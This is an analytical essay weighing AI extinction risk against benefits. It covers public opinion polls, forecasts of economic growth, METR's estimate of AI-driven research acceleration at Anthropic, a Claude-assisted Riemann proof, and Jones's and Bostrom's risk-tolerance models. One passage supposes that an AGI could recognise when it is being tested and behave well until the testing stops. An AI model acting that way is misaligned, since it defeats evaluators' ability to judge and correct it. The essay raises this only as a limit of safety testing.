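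Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Lennard could reply that she is talking about legislators and journalists, whose time is limited. Testing that would require counting hearings, bills and articles before and after the warnings.

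The idea that warnings of doom attract investors would have more support if internal documents showed companies planning the warnings as publicity, or if share prices rose afterwards. But Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Coxon's resignation doesn't look like marketing either, since he lost his unvested shares by leaving.

People with no AI to sell share the fears. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Wiener and Good worried about how to control clever machines in the 1960s, when there was hardly an industry to promote. In a survey of 327 language researchers in late 2022, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. University researchers also gain when their subject looks important, but much less than a company selling shares does.

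As with the successor view, we can't tell whether a claim is true from people's motives for making it, but their motives and shared culture do affect how far we should trust estimates that nobody can check. Many people at Anthropic have read the same books and talk mostly to one another, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred separate investigations. Ball is right that journalists should have asked where the 10% came from. But he says the real argument against the industry is about framing rather than probabilities, and an argument about framing can't show that we won't die from AI.

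### What the public has agreed to

Obsolete objects that no one voted for any of this. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's principles, but the question was how the model should behave, not whether anyone should build it. Amodei says society must have a say in how people use AI, which also leaves out whether to build it. Democracies didn't vote on the car or the internet beforehand either, but the makers of those technologies weren't warning that their inventions might kill everyone.

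In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Castro reports that in a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. These answers are mostly about daily life and local nuisances, and someone could give them without having any view on superintelligence.

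The Future of Life Institute asked more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions and people who would never accept it. Few people are likely to say they want an unproven machine cleverer than they are.

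Poll results depend heavily on wording and subject. *Measuring the Machine* reports that 59% of 2,407 Americans supported the "Pause letters" of 2023, but it uses that name both for calls to pause and for the statement on extinction, which didn't ask for a pause. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about machines that could have experiences, and only 31% of the American public agreed with a government ban, while 41% disagreed. Two-thirds of the public wanted immediate regulation. Among AI researchers, 41% favoured it and 40% opposed it.

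In October 2025 Altman said that 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, were using ChatGPT every week. Supporters of AI can fairly take this as evidence that people find the tools useful. According to a 2025 study by economists at OpenAI and elsewhere, nearly 80% of conversations with ChatGPT involved practical advice, looking things up or writing.

Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has not agreed to superintelligence, any more than someone who buys petrol has agreed to a hotter climate. She is choosing a product that already exists, and the company would build the next model even if she stopped using it. Her employer may also require her to use it. Her money helps fund more powerful AI, so she contributes to the risk without consenting to it. The nine-tenths of humanity who have never used the product would share the danger too.

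A survey answer isn't a considered choice either. People usually give one in a few seconds, with nothing at stake and without hearing the best case for the other side. Most would probably oppose letting companies build a machine that might kill everyone, and also oppose letting governments block research that might cure cancer, even if both questions were about the same machine. A citizens' assembly, which Obsolete suggests as one way to decide about recursive self-improvement, would give a random group of people time to question experts and confront the conflict between those answers. But it would still represent only one country. Americans, who answered nearly all of these surveys, are about 4% of the people a superintelligence could affect.

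## How large are the benefits, and what limits them?

Forecasts of AI's economic benefits differ enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to economic growth of more than 30% a year before 2100, while other economists have expected AI to add about 1% to output over a decade. Both camps think machines will do some tasks far better than people, and disagree mostly about the remaining tasks.

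### Weak links

Suppose a surveyor spends half her day measuring houses and half writing reports. If an AI writes the reports instantly, she can measure houses all day and get through twice as many. A still better AI would not help her. Her measuring is a *weak link*, a task that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the output of the whole process. In general, if the two kinds of task each take half the time at the start,

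output = 1 / (½/A + ½/B)

A is productivity in the automated tasks and B is productivity in the rest. Both start at 1, which makes output 1. Raising A to 10 raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As A grows without limit, the first term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and output approaches 2.

The limit of 2 holds only if AI never speeds up more than half the work. The table shows what happens as that share grows.

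| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Output if AI does it 10 times as fast | Output if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The remaining tasks can also get faster. If a drone halved the time it takes to measure a house, B would be 2, and with instant reports the surveyor's output would be 4. If reports cost nothing but visits are still expensive, some customers may also settle for a report based on photographs. The explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe requires the share in the first column to get very close to 100%, so it depends heavily on how quickly AI takes on new tasks.

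### Forecasts short of an explosion

Charles Jones was one of the economists who showed in 2018 that automated research could make growth explode. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti estimated how much American growth had come from shifting tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They then modeled what would happen if machines kept taking over tasks, in research as well as production. In the model, growth accelerates for 75 years, but so gradually that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The main reason is weak links, the slowly improving tasks that limit total output. The forecast would be too low if AI learned most office work within a few years, because earlier machines took over tasks much more slowly.

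Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) was the best-known low forecast of its time. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use it for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of doing them by about 14%, productivity rises by 0.66% over the decade. Goldman Sachs had forecast in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over a similar period.

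Acemoglu's method is easy to follow, but his inputs are dated. He estimated cost savings from experiments with early chatbots and left out any gains from new science. If AI could profitably do 40% of tasks and saved 30% of their cost, his method would give a gain of 12%, which is still only a little more than 1% a year over ten years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the gains to take decades for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and reorganising work around those products, which is slow. Factory owners who replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor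 think hospitals, courts and firms will need similar changes, and will make them cautiously where mistakes have serious consequences.

Chatbots have already spread much faster than electric motors did, and new firms can organise around AI from the start. But using a chatbot to draft a letter is more like swapping a factory's steam engine for an electric motor than rearranging the factory to suit the new motor.

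### What programmers and firms have gained so far

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their results are an early sign of what other trades might see, but they are poor judges of their own gains. In a 2025 experiment by METR, the research organisation that later examined the Hugging Face attack, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

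More recent figures are higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. It also cites Anthropic's report that the amount of code each of its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That does not mean they produced eight times as much useful software, because engineers also have to test the code, agree on what to build and find out what users want.

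Most firms have noticed much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The executives' answers are only impressions, and some of AI's value never appears in any firm's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues also mention experiments in which people said how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots. Judging by those amounts, users get substantially more value from chatbots than the companies earn in revenue. So AI in 2026 is probably worth more than the executives' answers suggest, but none of this evidence points to a tenfold gain in useful output.

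### Proofs that machines found

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and a computer can check their finished proofs. With so few bottlenecks, mathematics should benefit from AI early, and it did in 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Many consider it the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He says that he chose the approach and that Claude then made advances in areas of mathematics he had not mastered.

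He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Outsiders therefore had to check both the proof and the statement. Two organisations that work on Lean and its shared library of mathematics did so within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checking programs on a copy of the proof and certified that both were correct.

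Their certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a generalised version, on which many other results depend. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

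Other results from 2026 are harder for an outsider to assess. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that certain equations for fluids can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Anthropic has since claimed to have proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. None of these announcements came with an outside certificate like the one for the Riemann proof.

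The Riemann proof makes it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. The proof's practical value is much less clear, because the hypothesis has no immediate applications. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the proof but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Anthropic has used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, which should make it easier to understand. Human understanding is becoming the main limit on progress in mathematics. Testing limits other sciences even more, since no program can certify in a day that a drug works.

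### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine, because researchers can test ideas on computers but large tests are slow and expensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside estimate of how much AI has sped this work up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

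Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

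METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because a person's gain can be much larger than the company's. Weak links would produce such a gap even if everyone had answered accurately, since doing half the work 12 times as fast raises total output by a factor of only 1.85.

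The public can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk giving rivals a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the doubling look more impressive than it is.

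However, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR took no payment and that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A real speed-up of between about 1.3x and 3x seems likely.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, suggests in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of them changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that finding.

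### Will the speed-up feed itself?

One doubling doesn't guarantee another. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author also works at METR, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research is the growth in the efficiency of AI training methods divided by the growth in research effort. This is the ratio that Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32 for the American economy. In AI it is about 1, because efficiency and effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
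- The second quantity is how much each extra point on the capability index adds to research effort.
- The third is how many points better methods add to the index. Data on past models suggest a value of about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which compounds to about 9% a point, less than the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because people probably overestimate their own gains and research requires more than labour.

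Their estimate dates from September, before METR's report, and they expect the return to rise. The later polls suggest it may have risen already. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the reported twelvefold gain was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model were no more than about five points ahead of Mythos 5. But the comparison relies on the same casual answers that METR distrusted, so it can't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold.

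Even if AI does start to speed up its own development, the speedup might be temporary. AI could quickly improve the parts of model training that are easy to check, such as how fast code runs, until the other parts limited further progress. A program that already uses its chips at half their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Computing power for experiments could also run short. AI might also become much better at AI research and mathematics but improve slowly at messier work, in which case the laboratories would advance quickly while the rest of the economy barely changed.

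OpenAI said in July, however, that the share of its research computing power used to run AI that writes code had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the company finds this work very valuable. On present evidence, AI is speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the speedup can sustain itself.

### Problems that persist for other reasons

Even an AI that improved itself rapidly might do little about problems that don't come from a shortage of intelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft philosophy paper, argues that poverty and climate change are hard to solve partly because many people who act in their own short-term interest would have to change their behavior. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution for even a superintelligent AI to find.

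The paper also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it is always better. Bats and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their lives, and a machine could far exceed people in some ways while lacking what a particular problem requires. The paper's doubt that present methods can lead from fluent language to scientific creativity has lost some force, because the Riemann proof is at least one strong example of a language model contributing to original work. The point about cooperation holds however good the models get.

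Until about 2013, the usual treatment for hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, took up to a year, often made patients miserable and cured only around half of them. People wanted a better drug, but nobody knew how to make one. Researchers then developed pills that cure more than 95% of patients in two or three months. More intelligence would have helped a lot here, and an AI that found those pills ten years earlier could have saved many lives.

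The history of hepatitis C supports the optimists until 2013, but after that it supports the sceptics. The World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people still had the virus at the end of 2022, that only 36% of those infected had been diagnosed, and that 20% had received the new treatment. The remaining obstacles are mostly money, testing and organisation. Egypt, which once had one of the world's highest infection rates, tested tens of millions of people, treated about four million and cut the rate from around 10% to below 1%, using a cure that other governments could also have bought.

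Climate change, the draft's own example, is a harder political problem. Suppose closing a coal plant would cost a country $100 million and spare the rest of the world $300 million in damage. The world as a whole would gain, but the country would prefer that others close their plants instead. A better invention might remove this conflict, but knowing more about the climate does not. If solar power became so cheap that closing the plant cost nothing, the country would be willing to close it without a treaty.

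The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and countries that had resisted climate agreements installed them anyway. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024. Owners of existing plants want to keep earning money from them, power lines need permits, and some industries still lack a cheap alternative. Intelligence can make cooperation less necessary by making technology cheaper, but it can't make people accept a loss. It helps less when two countries claim the same island, because no invention will let both have it.

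The draft argues persuasively against one proposal, to build AI as fast as possible, with whatever power stations it needs, on the grounds that a superintelligence would later repair the climate. This would mean accepting a fairly certain harm in return for an invention that might never come, or that governments might refuse to use.

### What would settle it

The dispute about AI research could be settled soonest. Cotra's extrapolation will have failed if superintelligence has not arrived, or come very close, by November 2027. A second METR assessment that autumn would be a good test of whether the gains compound. If Anthropic were then improving its models at four or more times the old rate, without faster growth in staff or computing power, the gains would probably be compounding. If the rate were still only about twice the old one, the gain since 2025 would look more like a one-time increase.

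Companies could provide better evidence than polls. They could randomly assign teams a newer or older model and see whether research output rises by 15% for each point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, how fast their methods are becoming more efficient, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An easier substitute would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

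The best indicator of AI's effect on the economy is output per hour of work, which has grown by about 2% a year in the United States since the Second World War. If growth averaged more than 4% a year from 2027 to 2030, that would be strong evidence that the gains are spreading much faster than Jones and Tonetti expect. If it stayed near 2% through 2030 while the models kept improving, that would support their view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. A single good year would be weak evidence, because output per hour can also rise when firms dismiss their least productive workers in a recession.

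Medicine will take longer. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, and many fail in the middle stage, when researchers first test whether a drug works in patients. If drugs designed with AI passed that stage twice as often as others by the early 2030s, Amodei's compressed century would look much more plausible. If researchers used AI only to bring more drugs to trial, and those drugs failed as often as before, the limit would be our knowledge of the human body, which researchers can still test only as fast as patients fall ill and recover.

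## How much danger could the benefits justify?

Anyone who thinks AI could cure most diseases but could also kill everyone has to decide how much risk of extinction the cures would justify. Published answers range from almost none to anything short of certain extinction. The disagreement is less about AI than about how much extra wealth benefits the rich, how much extra years benefit people who already expect to live several more decades, and whether people who don't exist yet should count.

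### What a fortune is worth to the rich

An extra $100 matters more to a poor person than to a millionaire. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma), to describe how quickly the value of extra money falls as someone gets richer. When someone becomes ten times as rich, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to her if γ is 1, a hundredth as much if γ is 2, and a thousandth as much if γ is 3. Economists call the case where γ is 1 logarithmic utility, and by "utility" they mean how good a life is for the person living it.

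In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks when AI's riches would justify a risk of extinction. To compare money with death, he starts with the value of staying alive. American estimates value a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years she can expect to live. That is about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year, so on a scale where death scores 0, a year of life at today's standard of living scores about 6.

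In a simplified version of his problem, AI will either kill everyone at once or make everyone 50 times as rich. With logarithmic utility, the riches add ln 50, or about 3.9, so a year of life goes from 6 to 9.9. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 9.9 is more than 6, so the largest acceptable risk is

1 − 6 / (6 + ln 50) ≈ 39%

If γ is more than 1, multiplying consumption by c raises utility by (1 − c^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1), which never exceeds 1/(γ − 1).

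| γ | Value added by 50 times the consumption | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 39% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8% | 8% |

Jones finds the top right-hand entry unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values of γ above 1. But the rows that allow only small risks depend on a strong claim about how good life can get. If γ is 2, no amount of money can raise the value of a year of life above 7, only a sixth more than the value of an average American's year now. If the best possible life were twice as good as today's, the same calculation would justify a 50% risk.

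The formula also fails for the poor. With γ at 2, it gives a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that billions of people would be better off dead, though they plainly disagree. A formula that fails at low incomes may also fail at enormous incomes that nobody has ever had.

### Growth and longer lives

Jones's own models take time into account. In the first, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction each year. He tries 1% and 2%, figures he describes as "completely made up". With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of killing them. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never switch it on. With γ at 2 and a 1% annual risk, they should stop after four and a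 half years, when they would be 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk of extinction.

His second model has a single risk at the start, like the simplified case, and compares AI with an economy that grows by 2% a year without it. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
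| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the values in the first two rows are lower than in the simplified case because people who refuse the gamble still get rich, just later.

The bottom row is so much higher because, in this model, extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes a 1% chance of dying each year, so the future loses 2% of its value annually. If AI halves the death rate, the annual loss falls to 1.5% and the future is worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk.

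If γ is 2, even infinite wealth could not justify the risk Evan Hubinger estimates, which is more than 10% within a decade. That risk might be acceptable if AI also improved medicine enough to raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, as the bottom row assumes.

### What safety would be worth

The same value of life suggests how much people should pay to reduce the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is about 5% of GDP a year when spread over 20 years. His fuller model allows for the chance that the money achieves little. In most of his scenarios, the model still justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly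 $300 billion, less than half of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest in 2026.

For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That shows such spending is possible, though not that it was wise. In *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, Klement says the 2025 paper gives much higher figures for some cases, including 29.5% of GDP a year if the welfare of children and grandchildren counts.

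Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he doesn't claim to know the right amount to spend. At first he thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics, according to DT Next. The hardest number to estimate is how much risk a given sum would remove, since nobody knows whether ten times the money would produce a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fear may not make people spend more, either. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that greater existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it.

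### Forty years against 1,400

Nick Bostrom goes much further than Jones by treating longer life as the main benefit. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that everyone also dies if nobody does; about 170,000 people already die every day.

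His first calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly chance of dying of about 0.07%. If medicine could keep everyone at that level, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence with a risk x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

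which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom writes on his website that it becomes "clear" that we would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In a version he posted for discussion, he calls this "plausible", which is easier to defend because nobody has yet shown that any treatment can stop ageing.

The 97% figure also depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year. If they discount later years by 3% annually, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 of today's years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the largest acceptable risk falls to about 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it rises to about 72%.

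### What waiting costs

People could also launch AI later, rather than today or never. Bostrom therefore also assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, while one person in 40 dies of other causes each year.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay removes 5 percentage points of it. But 2.5% of people die during that year and lose their 50% chance of a good outcome, a loss of 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly better. When the risk reaches just under 20%, the gain and the loss are both about 2 points, and it is time to launch. The table shows how long people should wait at this rate of progress.

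| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count 3% less annually | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| The same, and life after AI is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, and people dislike gambling with their years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

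The best delay can be shorter when safety progress is faster, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. Each day 170,000 people die, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population, whereas Bostrom's rate of one in 40 is 2.5%. Most people with 40 years left will die in old age, so relatively few of them will die in the next ten years. With the real death rate, the same rule would favor launching once the risk falls to about 7%. A risk that started at 20% would then justify waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months.

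In a longer model, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once developers have a finished AGI to study. The risk then falls at 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. On these assumptions it is often best to hurry towards AGI and then hold it back for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, in one version of the model the best pause is about nine months.

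The advice to hurry depends on those two rates, which nobody has measured. A finished AGI might be harder to study than its predecessors if it understood that people were testing it and behaved well until they stopped. Bostrom's simulated tests can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. By Jones's figures, that difference could determine whether to launch.

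Ordinary medical progress would make waiting less harmful. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that within five years medicine will slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then do less harm than waiting ten years does now. He thinks weaker AI might help produce such treatments. If so, specialised tools for biology would weaken the case for hurrying to build superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

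### People who don't exist yet

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper, counts only the interests of people now alive and mostly measures them in years of healthy life. In the discussion under the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view as a whole, but wanted to know what it implied because it might be part of a more plausible view. Another reader pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a slim hope of immortality, and we might not be here if they had.

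Kulveit also expected readers to take the paper as vague support for going faster. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark of Anthropic summarized it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026). Bostrom himself says the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

He had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which counts everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of about that length in exchange. The 62 million people who die in a year of delay still matter, but so many more might live over the next billion years that safety nearly always takes priority.

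This assumes that waiting is fairly safe. If nuclear war or some other disaster had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of ending civilisation, a century of delay would cancel out the whole percentage point. It also assumes that something is lost if happy people never exist, which many philosophers deny because there is nobody to suffer the loss.

Concern for the future can also favour accepting more risk. When Jones gives later generations much more weight, AI that brings infinite wealth but no extra years justifies a risk of only 3% when γ is 2. If it also halves the death rate, the justified risk rises to 91%, because in his model refusing AI means nobody ever gets the longer lives. In "Astronomical Waste", people who wait still get the benefits later. Longer lives also mean a larger population, which a utilitarian counts as a gain.

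Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democracies cannot use the 2003 argument as a guide, because it would require reducing existential risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from people now alive. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the gains to present citizens, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, and Jones's figure of 1% of GDP supports this.

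### Now, later or never

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until its risk has stopped falling, and only then use calculations like his. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends his model by adding the option to pause while safety improves. In August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in the code, and the corrected results showed that pausing was best in some cases that the original had missed. A model that compares only building AI now with never building it can therefore make a risk look acceptable even when waiting would reduce it.

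Defenders of speed reply that pauses may go badly in practice. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, the work could move to secret military projects, or faster chips could accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous jump in AI when work resumed. A temporary pause might also become permanent if society put off the launch each time the date arrived, which he compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that the risk is acceptable today.

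### Calculating with guesses

In Jones's first model, raising the invented figure for AI risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by far more than that. Tan cites work by Martin Weitzman and others arguing that standard expected-utility calculations break down when people are deeply uncertain about a catastrophe, and that strong precautions are then justified. In such cases, the expected loss depends almost entirely on the worst outcomes, about which there are no data.

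A defender of such calculations can answer that a government has to allow AI development or ban it even if nobody states a probability, and either choice implies a judgment about whether the risk is low enough. A calculation at least shows which guesses matter. Jones's calculations suggest that finding out whether AI can halve death rates would do more to settle the question than a better forecast of growth.

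Both men also treat the launch as a single event, but developers release new models every few months. If ten successive systems each carried a 5% risk of extinction, the risk from each might seem tolerable given its benefits, but the combined risk would be about 40%. A limit on acceptable risk therefore has to cover the whole series.

### Bets that can end everything

Expected value means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. It works well for an insurer, because premiums from some houses cover losses on others. Human extinction can't be offset this way, because nobody would be left to try again.

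Bostrom admits that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. He accounts for this by assuming a mild aversion to risk, taken from health economics. Under that assumption, however, someone should still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Many people would refuse those odds, and that doesn't seem irrational.

A different weakness of Jones's calculation is that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of death is the same. In the second case, nine-tenths of humanity survives and can raise children and continue the work of those who died. Jones says that many people think extinction is worse, and that the acceptable risk would be lower if they are right. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of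 people and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

Public opinion is less clear. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

Anyone who rejects expected value needs another rule. One option is to refuse any large, avoidable chance of extinction, and to weigh harms and benefits in the usual way below that limit. This is more workable than refusing all risk of extinction, because humanity also runs some risk of destroying itself without superintelligence, and AI might reduce that risk. Where to set the limit would be a moral decision that could not be settled by estimating growth or life expectancy.

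### Who has agreed to the risk

A surgeon who operates on an unwilling adult commits assault, even if the operation is likely to succeed. Building superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people at once, and their interests differ. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes AI will give everyone, so she loses almost no life expectancy by waiting another year. A man of 85 has about a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year. If the risk from AI is falling by a tenth annually, he does best if superintelligence is launched as soon as that risk drops below about 50%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason to hurry.

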